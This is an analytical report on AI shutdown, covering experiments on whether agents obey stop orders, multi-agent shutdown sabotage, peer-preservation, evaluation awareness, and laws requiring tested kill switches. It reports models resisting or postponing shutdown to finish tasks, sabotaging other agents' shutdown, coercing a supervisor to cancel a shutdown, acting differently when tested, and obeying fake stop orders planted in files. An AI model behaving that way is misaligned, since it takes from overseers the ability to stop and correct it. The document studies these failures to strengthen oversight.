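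These are good objections to a prediction of catastrophe, but they are less reassuring to an operator. A company that never thought about shutdown will deploy its agent without an instruction to comply with it, and in tests without that instruction, three models resisted about nine times in ten. Even Grok 4's best result would place a requested stop at the lowest level of the functional safety standard.

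A clear instruction also covers only the stops its author had in mind. If a model works out case by case that a stop would interfere with its task, someone has to anticipate every form a stop can take. If one general rule reliably makes the model put people's orders first, the problem is much easier. Both teams tested the same kind of shutdown, so their results can't show which of these is true.

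### Stop orders during ordinary work

Biyani and colleagues tested several kinds of stop order in more ordinary work. They cut off recordings of AI agents partway through a task, inserted a stop order, and asked a model to continue from there. Fifty recordings came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of software bugs to fix, and 50 from Terminal-Bench 2, a set of jobs for an agent that types commands into a computer. The other 50 came from SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' sessions with a coding agent. Using seven models, six wordings of the order and ten interruption points per recording, the researchers ran 63,000 tests. They include Thornley, who proposed training agents to be neutral about when shutdown comes.

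The model could stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it, or first check a digital signature that proved the order came from a trusted operator. The researchers blocked any further commands, so the test shows what the model set out to do next, but not whether a running agent would have shut down.

Models failed to stop in 0.8 per cent of tests on SWE-bench Verified, 1.4 per cent on SWE-chat and 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2. Before adding the signature check, the researchers ran a smaller version of the experiment, with 300 tests per model on each of two benchmarks. They also hid fake stop orders, which the agents were supposed to ignore, in files and query results that the agents read while working. The table compares the results on Terminal-Bench 2.

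| Model | Did not stop, signature check available | Did not stop, no signature check | Stopped for a fake order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

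Without a way to check who sent a shutdown order, most models were either hard to stop or easy to fool. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed nearly every genuine order and most of the fake ones. Fable 5 ignored almost all the fake orders, but also almost a quarter of the genuine ones. A company that tests only whether its agent obeys genuine orders would rate Gemini highly and miss that anyone who can get text into a file can usually switch it off.

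Fable 5's rate fell from 23 per cent to zero when the signature check was available. The check may not account for the whole drop, because the researchers also told the models who the trusted operator was and listed the permitted responses. They reported no results for fake orders in the version with signatures, so it is uncertain how well the check protects against them.

Some models confirmed that an order was genuine and still did not stop. On SWE-chat, 61 per cent of the failures came after a successful check. These cases made up less than 1 per cent of all SWE-chat tests, and the figures for the two benchmarks are lower still.

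The researchers had another AI model classify the reason given in each failure. The table groups their categories.

| What the model wrote when it did not stop | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2 | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task comes first, or is nearly finished | 26% | 27% | 34% |
| The order looks suspicious | 8% | 39% | 21% |
| It took the order for a deadline, or agreed to stop but chose to postpone | 6% | 1% | 19% |
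| No reason | 52% | 24% | 9% |
| Something else | 8% | 9% | 17% |

Resistance is clearest when a model puts its task ahead of the order to stop. This accounts for about 1 per cent of all tests on Terminal-Bench 2 and less on the other two. The figure could be higher, because many models gave no reason, and the reason a model gives may not be why it acted. Misreadings of the order are easier to recognise. When an order said that the agent had used 95 per cent of its computing budget and had to stop, Kimi K3 wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

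With signatures available, models failed least often when the order explained that the requesting team had cancelled the task. This fits the unfinished-work explanation, since nobody wants a cancelled task finished. On SWE-chat, the failure rate was 0.3 per cent for this order and 2.7 per cent for a plain request to stop now. Qwen ignored the plain request 18 per cent of the time. A company that relies partly on requested stops should therefore test the exact words its staff would use, and could add to the order that it no longer needs the work.

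The timing of the shutdown order also mattered, but its effect was not consistent. DeepSeek's failure rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 1.6 per cent early in the recording to 6.1 per cent near the end, when the model was more likely to describe its work as almost done. On Terminal-Bench 2, Qwen's rate fell from 22 to 3 per cent, mostly because it treated the order as suspicious less often. Drills that always interrupt an agent at the same stage of its work could therefore miss failures that are more common at other stages.

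Four of the seven models had no failures on SWE-chat, in about 3,000 tests each. If the tests were independent, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 0.1 per cent on their failure rates. But the tests reuse 50 recordings and six wordings. If each recording counts only once, the upper limit is 6 per cent.

A model can also resist shutdown before anyone orders it. ShutdownMod would count an agent that persuaded its operator never to order a stop as fully compliant. Anthropic reported a test of this kind of resistance in 2025, in the system card (a developer's published account of how it tested a model) for Claude 4. As Thorstad describes it, the model read fictional emails revealing that a supervisor planned to shut it down at five o'clock, and it tried to coerce him into cancelling the plan. Nobody had asked the model to stop, so its response to an order would not have predicted this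 behavior.

### When another agent is present

The two tests so far involve one agent facing its own shutdown. *Shutdown Sabotage Propensities in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), by Knecht, Schaller and colleagues at the universities of Stuttgart and Oxford, tested whether agents in groups, built on 17 different models, would interfere with another agent's shutdown. They interfered in 38.3 per cent of runs with several agents and 8.4 per cent of control runs, according to Financial Express.

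etailment's *KI-Agenten sabotieren Abschaltung in 38,3 Prozent der Versuche* (2026) explains that the researchers told the agents only to explore their surroundings. The agents had no task to finish, so the explanation that best fits Palisade's results, that agents resist shutdown to complete a task, does not apply. An agent with nothing else to do may instead treat another agent's impending shutdown as the problem it is meant to solve. When the researchers gave the agents an unrelated task, the interference almost stopped. Agents in real use nearly always have a task, so the 38.3 per cent figure is a poor guide to how often they would interfere.

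The rate rose again when the agent's task triggered the shutdown. Any agent whose job includes switching off other agents is in that position. Companies that want to automate shutdowns therefore have a reason to use ordinary software for the final step, as Lu's coordinated shutdown does, rather than another agent.

Agents also interfered more when the shutdown looked permanent and when more agents were present. They interfered less when the other agent was a stranger or when the shutdown looked routine. Forbidding interference reduced it but did not eliminate it. For the payment company, a monthly drill that stops one agent for a few minutes is therefore close to the easiest case, but an emergency may require permanently removing an agent that has worked with others for months, which is close to the hardest. Some drills should look permanent to the agents and include the whole group.

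Other experiments also found that models behave differently when another agent is involved. In *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, four models faced decisions about their own shutdown, with and without another agent in the scenario. GPT-4o acted to preserve itself in 1 per cent of cases when alone and 43 per cent with another agent. For Gemini 3 Flash, the rates were 2 and 83 per cent. Not every model followed this pattern, and some complied fully. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter, Crispino and colleagues (2026) only told models about their past dealings with another agent, without asking them to protect it. The models still protected it in up to 99 per cent of cases, and did so more often when it had been cooperative.

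All three experiments used invented situations, so the models may have been acting out a story about loyal machines, and the results don't measure how often agents protect each other in real use. The differences between conditions are better evidence than the rates, because the same models behaved differently when only the other agents around them had changed. A company that has tested its payment agent and records agent separately therefore can't assume that both will stop when told to if they are working together.

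### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, can distort a shutdown test in either direction. A model may resist an order it would obey in real use because it takes the test for a puzzle, or obey an order it would otherwise ignore because it has learned to behave well in safety tests. An artificial setting is therefore as much a reason to doubt low rates of resistance as to doubt the high rates Palisade reported.

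The second distortion is more dangerous, because it makes a stop look reliable. Suppose a model would ignore 20 per cent of real stop orders, but recognises 95 per cent of tests and always obeys in those. It would fail only 1 per cent of tests, and a company that ran 100 of them would have a better than one in three chance of seeing no failures. If the model recognised every test, it would pass them all, however many the company ran. A drill of a requested stop has the same limit, because it measures only how the model behaves in situations that look like drills.

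Biyani and colleagues tested how recognisable their tests were by asking two other models to estimate the chance that a transcript came from an evaluation. The two benchmarks averaged 0.92 and 0.97 even before the stop order appeared. The SWE-chat sessions scored 0.43 before the order and 0.79 with the shutdown exchange included, so the exchange itself made them look like tests. However, the same judges gave genuine transcripts from deployed systems an average of 0.81. They evidently suspected tests too readily, which makes the 0.79 weaker evidence that the sessions looked artificial. SWE-chat sessions scored 0.74 when the order came late and 0.85 when it came early, perhaps because the judges saw more real work before a late order.

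Outside judges gave these scores, not the tested models. The scores measure how much evidence of a test each transcript contains, but not whether the tested model noticed that evidence or behaved differently because of it. The failure rates don't show this either, because the SWE-chat tests, which were the hardest to recognise, produced more failures than SWE-bench Verified but fewer than Terminal-Bench 2, and the three sets also differed in their tasks and scoring rules.

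Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) studied test awareness more directly and concluded, as their title states, that *Large language models often know when they are being evaluated*. In news.at's *KI-Kontrollverlust schreitet durch rasante Entwicklung rasch voran*, Stefan Szeider of TU Wien gives his expert impression, rather than a measurement, that models increasingly notice tests and then behave differently. He compares this to a medicine that works differently in trials than in patients.

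The payment company can make its drills harder to recognise by interrupting real work. If staff stop one run in 200 at random, using the same words and channel as in an emergency, the agent can't tell from the order itself that it is a drill. But in many emergencies the agent has already done something wrong, and its own record shows this. Random drills almost always interrupt harmless work, so they reveal little about how an agent responds when it has just broken a rule. The company could plant a mistake before the drill, such as the forged supplier account, but the agent might recognise it as planted.

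### Whether newer models resist less

The published results do not yet show whether resistance to shutdown is rising or falling. GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted in most of Palisade's original runs, while their successors, GPT-5.6-Sol and Grok 4.6, failed to stop in less than half a per cent of ShutdownMod's main tests. Differences between the tests could account for the whole drop. Palisade's models could interfere with the shutdown itself, whereas ShutdownMod's models only replied to an order and were given a list of permitted responses. Without that list and the signature check, Grok 4.6 carried on in 7 per cent of tests on Terminal-Bench 2.

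The three models that resisted shutdown most in Palisade's tests were also the most capable of the 13, according to Thorstad. If capability caused the resistance, later models should resist more. However, comparing models from different developers at one time cannot separate the effect of capability from that of differences in training. Two of the three also complied almost every time when told to allow shutdown.

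Measuring a trend requires running the same test on successive models from the same developer. This would not be expensive. In December 2025, BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, hosted one-week projects, and one participant set out to replicate Palisade's test from start to finish. The difficulty is running enough tests. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, researchers need about 4,700 independent tests of each model. ShutdownMod has about 3,000 per model in each of its three sets, and they are not independent. It could reliably detect a return to Palisade's rates, but not a gradual change at the low rates found in its main tests.

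Repeating an old test creates another problem, because developers train models on internet text that includes published tests and discussions of them. A new model may therefore obey the stop order in Palisade's maths test because it has seen that test, and still ignore an unfamiliar one. Biyani and colleagues raise this concern about fixed scenarios in general. Their method helps by letting researchers use new recordings each time, but their paper prints the six stop orders, so future models may learn to recognise those.

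A better approach is to give each new model both the old public test and a new, unpublished one. If later models improve equally on both, they have probably become easier to stop, but if they improve only on the public test, they have probably just learned that test. The two tests have to be equally difficult, which researchers can check by giving the unpublished one to older models, as long as developers still make them available.

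## Duties to have a shutdown capability and duties to prove it

Developers decide for themselves which shutdown tests to run on a new model and what to publish about the results. Governments have begun to consider rules that would limit that choice, and these rules vary in strictness. A regulator could require the payment company to have a shutdown controller, to maintain it as the system changes, to demonstrate that it halts the agents, or to let outsiders check it repeatedly.

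The four duties have different effects once the controller develops a hidden fault. Suppose that six months after installation, an update moves the job scheduler out of the controller's reach. The company still meets a duty to have a controller. It is breaching a duty to maintain the controller, but neither the company nor the regulator knows this. A demonstration on installation day would have revealed a controller that never worked, but this fault appeared later. A repeated check could find it. An outsider should be involved because the company's engineers may rely on the same outdated list of servers as the controller does.

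### What existing rules require

Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, including international agreements and companies' own policies. Seven contain binding requirements on stopping AI systems. That proportion depends partly on which instruments he included, because a voluntary framework cannot bind anyone, however thoroughly it covers stopping. None of the forty fully explains how several parties should coordinate a stop, what they must preserve, or when the system may run again.

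His incident study found no stop in about 80 per cent of cases. It suggests that a duty to have a stop would supply the technical capacity that agentic and physical systems mostly lacked, but not the legal authority that was mostly missing in cases of deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores. Two models coded the incidents under a protocol he had fixed in advance. Both used the same accounts of harm, so if an account left out an intervention, both would have recorded that there was none, and their agreement would not reveal the error.

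The best-known binding requirement to have a shutdown capability is Article 14(4)(e) of the EU's AI Act. The provider of a high-risk system must build it so that the people overseeing it can interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The provider must also assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements before selling it, usually without an outside body, and again after a substantial modification. This assessment is a limited form of proof, but Article 14 sets no schedule for testing the button once the system is in use. Another article requires a business using the system to suspend it when the business has reason to think it poses certain risks. Perez objects that the Act doesn't specify who may order the suspension, what evidence they need or when the system may resume.

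The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that amendments in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems with listed uses, such as recruitment or credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. The payment company's agent would probably fall outside both groups, because paying invoices is not one of the listed uses.

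In 2023, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. Its item Manage 2.4 recommends that organisations have and apply mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" AI systems whose performance or results are inconsistent with their intended use. It also recommends assigning responsibilities that people understand, so a shutdown switch that nobody knows they may use would not satisfy it. Manage 2.4 does not call for an outside check.

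### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. Congress has passed no law on stopping AI systems. According to Perez, an executive order of June 2026 recognises the risks of advanced AI and AI agents but does not establish who may order a halt. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Representative Ted Lieu introduced on 23 July as H.R. 9917, would give that power to the Secretary of Homeland Security.

Under the sponsor's text, dated ten days before the introduction, the Secretary must require large AI companies to "maintain a technical capability" to stop a model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The duty covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI and offer it to others, and systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop.

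The text also lists degraded modes, including throttling, restricting a capability, and moving dependent operations to "a backup system or an earlier version". However, the Secretary only has to consider requiring these measures, and must also consider the risk that they could disrupt critical infrastructure. The final rules might therefore require a company to be able to withdraw its model but not to prepare a fallback for the customers who depend on it.

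The bill sets no schedule for testing. The Secretary could order a shutdown only after an incident, and would have to verify it by audit, inspection or similar means only after the company confirmed that it had obeyed. Officials could investigate a company at other times but would not have to, so the first outside check of a shutdown might come during an emergency. The word "maintain" may let the Secretary require tests by regulation, though a company could argue in court that it does not.

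One clause weakens the duty to maintain. A technical defect does not count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. Suppose a company's shutdown mechanism breaks in January, nobody tests it, and it fails when the Secretary orders a shutdown in June. Read literally, the clause would let the company escape a penalty by repairing the mechanism in July. A company that tested monthly would have found the fault by February but gained no legal advantage. Penalties are otherwise up to $2 million a day for most violations and up to $20 million a day for violating the section on orders.

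Companies would have to report an incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, and interference with a lawful shutdown instruction counts as an incident even if it harms nobody. The definition excludes anything that happens in structured testing, so a company would have to report a model that ignored a stop order in real use but not one that did so in a drill. This exclusion makes companies less afraid of testing, since they can look for faults without giving the government evidence against themselves. It also means that the regulator may never learn that a company's shutdown mechanism keeps failing its tests.

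No bill, including this one, has yet given the federal government such a power. *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a Bureau of AI blog post of 23 November 2026, counted three California and federal proposals for emergency shutdowns then under discussion, none of which had become law.

### California: from a vetoed switch to a tested one

California's *SB 1047*, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed on 29 September 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". From January 2026, it would also have required them to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. An earlier draft of the bill would have required developers to have the capability to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before they began training a model.

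The annual audit would have gone further than the federal bill does, but a compliance audit does not necessarily test whether a shutdown works. An auditor can confirm that a developer has a shutdown procedure, and that the right people have signed it, without watching anyone use it.

The state's next steps did not include a shutdown switch. Experts whom Newsom had asked for advice did not mention one in their June 2025 report, according to TechRepublic's *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say*. SB 53, which Newsom signed that year, mainly requires developers to disclose how they manage risk. The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) lists six main obligations, including safety frameworks, incident reports and whistleblower protection, but no duty to be able to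 shut a model down.

SB 53 could still require shutdown tests indirectly. According to a California State Assembly analysis, large developers must comply with the safety frameworks they publish, so a developer that promised quarterly shutdown tests in its framework would have to run them. But Perez found no leading developer whose framework commits it to designing interruptible models or provides for halting a model already in operation.

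After the Hugging Face attack, Newsom returned to the idea he had vetoed, as CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) points out. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which he signed on 18 September, gave state officials until 16 November to recommend changes to the law. They had to assess whether the state could require a kill switch for the most advanced models, with its efficacy "verified on an ongoing basis" by an independent verification organisation. Such an organisation would need enough technical expertise to review AI systems, and the state would certify it under another new law. The order itself placed no duty on developers.

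The resulting 85-page report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, proposes both duties. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises the report's main recommendation on shutdown as "verified risk-containment protocols" for companies to shut down their own models. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, developers of large systems would have to demonstrate that they can shut them down in an emergency.

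Wiblin explains in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that each company would need a tested shutdown plan, checked by an independent evaluator, to demonstrate its shutdown capability. The company would also have to look for ways the shutdown could fail. The model might resist, it might copy its weights to another machine, or outsiders might gain access to the shutdown controls. An ordinary test of the switch would miss these failures, because the model behaves normally during the test and nobody attacks the controls.

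The plan also has to cover more than the developer's own software. Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, an article in an Emirati newspaper, describes protocols that companies would draw up with their cloud providers for halting training, disabling autonomous agents and restricting access. Independent technical bodies would test these protocols periodically, though the article gives no interval. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, evaluators would send their findings to state regulators without redactions.

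Wiblin, who supports the plan, emphasises that companies would have to prove compliance, rather than evaluators having to prove a violation. A court could prohibit a company from developing its models further until it showed that it complied. Under the federal bill, by contrast, an untested shutdown mechanism counts as adequate until it fails.

The report also recommends letting the state order a shutdown when danger is imminent and the company does not act. Officials could do this before an incident occurs, which the federal bill would not allow. But according to Al Bayan, the plan states that models already running on independent outside servers are hard to disable. A developer could pass every shutdown test on its own machines and still be unable to stop those copies.

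The recommendations need legislation, and lawmakers return on 7 December 2026. Wiblin expects a law passed in the ordinary way next year to take effect in January 2028. An urgency measure would take effect as soon as the governor signed it, but it needs a two-thirds vote in both houses. A simple majority could pass a law in a special session, and it would take effect about three months after the session ended. Wiblin also says there are not yet enough qualified evaluators to audit every developer in depth. The September order gives officials until May 2027 to publish the criteria for certifying verification organisations.

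All these proposals also focus on large developers. A stop at the developer would not reach the payment company's agents, because the company hosts their model itself. Perez would impose a duty to maintain a stop at each point where someone can halt an agentic system. He would also give public authorities emergency power over the computing infrastructure, and give regulators and independent evaluators a right to see the evidence they need. His proposal fits the shutdown path better, because it would reach the company that controls the scheduler and the credentials. But it would also cover far more companies, most of which could not afford the scrutiny that California plans for a handful of developers.

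### A testing duty in algorithmic trading

Finance already has a compulsory test of a kill switch. EU Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to have "kill functionality", which means they can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders at every trading venue they connect to. Firms must also be able to trace each order to the algorithm and the trader, desk or client responsible for it. Their compliance staff must have either direct access to the kill function or constant contact with someone who does.

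Every year the firm has to assess its trading systems and controls, including the kill function, and test whether they withstand heavy load. The tests use twice the highest message count and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. Testing under load addresses the weakness that Waymo's confirmation process showed in the San Francisco power cut. Risk managers write a report on the assessment, internal auditors, if the firm has any, examine the report, and senior managers approve it.

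The firm must run the load tests without affecting live trading, so the tests are simulations, which may miss faults in the live system. The firm also runs the tests itself. Regulators can demand details, but no outsider has to watch the kill function work.

| Rule or proposal | Status | Possess a stop | Maintain it | Demonstrate it | Repeated outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes | Only through the Act's general duties | In the assessment before sale | No |
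| NIST, Manage 2.4 | Voluntary | Recommended | Recommended | No | No |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill | Yes | Yes | Only after an order | No |
| SB 1047 | Vetoed | Yes | Implied | Not necessarily | Yearly audit of compliance |
| SB 53 | In force | No | No | No | No |
| California's 2026 report | Recommendation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Delegated Regulation 2017/589 | In force | Yes | Yes | Yearly, by the firm itself | No |

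The trading rule shows that regulators can write a numerical testing duty and apply it to a whole industry. But cancelling orders is a narrower task than stopping an AI agent. Every order goes to a known venue, which can confirm whether it is still open, and a trading algorithm does not start helpers on other machines. An AI rule would have to specify how much of the agent's work the stop must reach, or companies could choose an easy test. A yearly test may also be too infrequent for AI. In the earlier example, a stop that breaks once every five years still failed on about 9 per cent of demands, even with a complete test every year.

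### Objections to compulsory live tests

California's plan could lead to tests on models that millions of people are using, and a live test of a whole service would interrupt all of them. A company that promises customers 99.9 per cent availability can be down for almost nine hours a year, and four five-minute tests would use only 20 minutes of that. But the harm can last longer than the test, because some customers' systems will fail and not recover when the service returns. Those customers had no working fallback, so a real shutdown would have hurt them more. That is a good reason to warn them and help them prepare, but not to cut off a hospital at a time the regulator chooses.

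A law could limit the disruption by requiring frequent partial tests and a rare full one, announced in advance. It could also require a full test before each new model enters service, when there are no users to interrupt. After Salem, the US nuclear regulator similarly had staff test the breakers before each startup. A test before a model enters service would miss faults that appear only under load or after later changes, so it could reduce the number of live tests but not replace them. Where halting is dangerous, the operator should first prove that the work can move to a backup.

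A control that can halt every copy of a model at once is itself a security risk, because an attacker could use it to cause an outage or disable it before an attack. Much of this risk comes from having the control at all, but testing adds to it because more people learn how the control works and when the company will use it. An evaluator therefore should not hold the credentials. The company can operate the control while the evaluator watches and independently checks that everything has stopped. The federal bill would also exempt from disclosure laws the nonpublic information that companies submit, which would keep details of a weak control from attackers but also from customers who might want to know about it.

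Requiring two people to approve a shutdown protects against a stolen password but makes the shutdown less reliable. If each person is reachable 95 per cent of the time, independently of the other, both are reachable about 90 per cent of the time. If either may act alone, at least one is reachable 99.75 per cent of the time. A company could let one person stop a single agent or region and require two to stop the whole service. But in an attack as fast as the one on Hugging Face, the wait for a second approval could matter.

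Critics also expect compulsory tests to become a formality. Newsom's report aims to prevent what the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026) calls "regulatory theater". The worry has a basis in how evaluators work now. Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the Assembly member behind California's law on AI auditors, told CalMatters that evaluators' contracts with the companies they assess can create a conflict of interest. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so the companies keep working with them.

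California's report recommends that the state license evaluators and revoke the licences of those that lack independence or expertise, according to CalMatters. It also suggests considering whether officials should assign evaluators to companies. Assigning them would weaken the commercial pressure, but an independent evaluator could still run an easy test. Deepwater Horizon's crew ran the weekly tests the rules required, but those tests did not exercise the miswired valve.

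A better test would include faults that the company does not know about. The evaluator could start ten harmless agents missing from the company's records and count how many the shutdown stops. If it stops six, the company has a rough estimate of how well the shutdown works on unlisted agents, although real ones may be harder to find. The evaluator should also examine the company's own tests, because outside visits will be too rare to establish much on their own. After five yearly tests without a failure, the evaluator could say with 95 per cent confidence only that the shutdown fails less than about 45 per cent of the time.

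The most political objection is that governments may misuse an effective shutdown capability. An official could order a shutdown on weak evidence or to punish a company, and an order that takes effect immediately does damage before a court can review it. Under the federal bill, a company has 48 hours to petition the Secretary, who then has five days to decide. If the Secretary does not respond, the petition is treated as refused. The company's model could therefore be off for a week before the petition is resolved. The company could also go to a federal appeals court, but the bill sets no deadline for the court's ruling.

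UA.News reports that California's plan has more safeguards. Officials would need compelling evidence to issue an order, and they would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order once the danger passed. The state's emergency services office would investigate after every order. A developer could ask a court to suspend the order but would have to obey it in the meantime. Wiblin still expects companies to challenge the shutdown power on due process grounds.

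These disputes are about who may order a shutdown, which a legislature can settle separately from whether companies must test their ability to carry one out. In a compulsory test, the company triggers the shutdown itself at an agreed time, and the state gains no power to trigger one at any other time. Proving that a shutdown works does make a bad order easier to carry out, but the government got Fable 5 and Mythos 5 withdrawn without any testing law.
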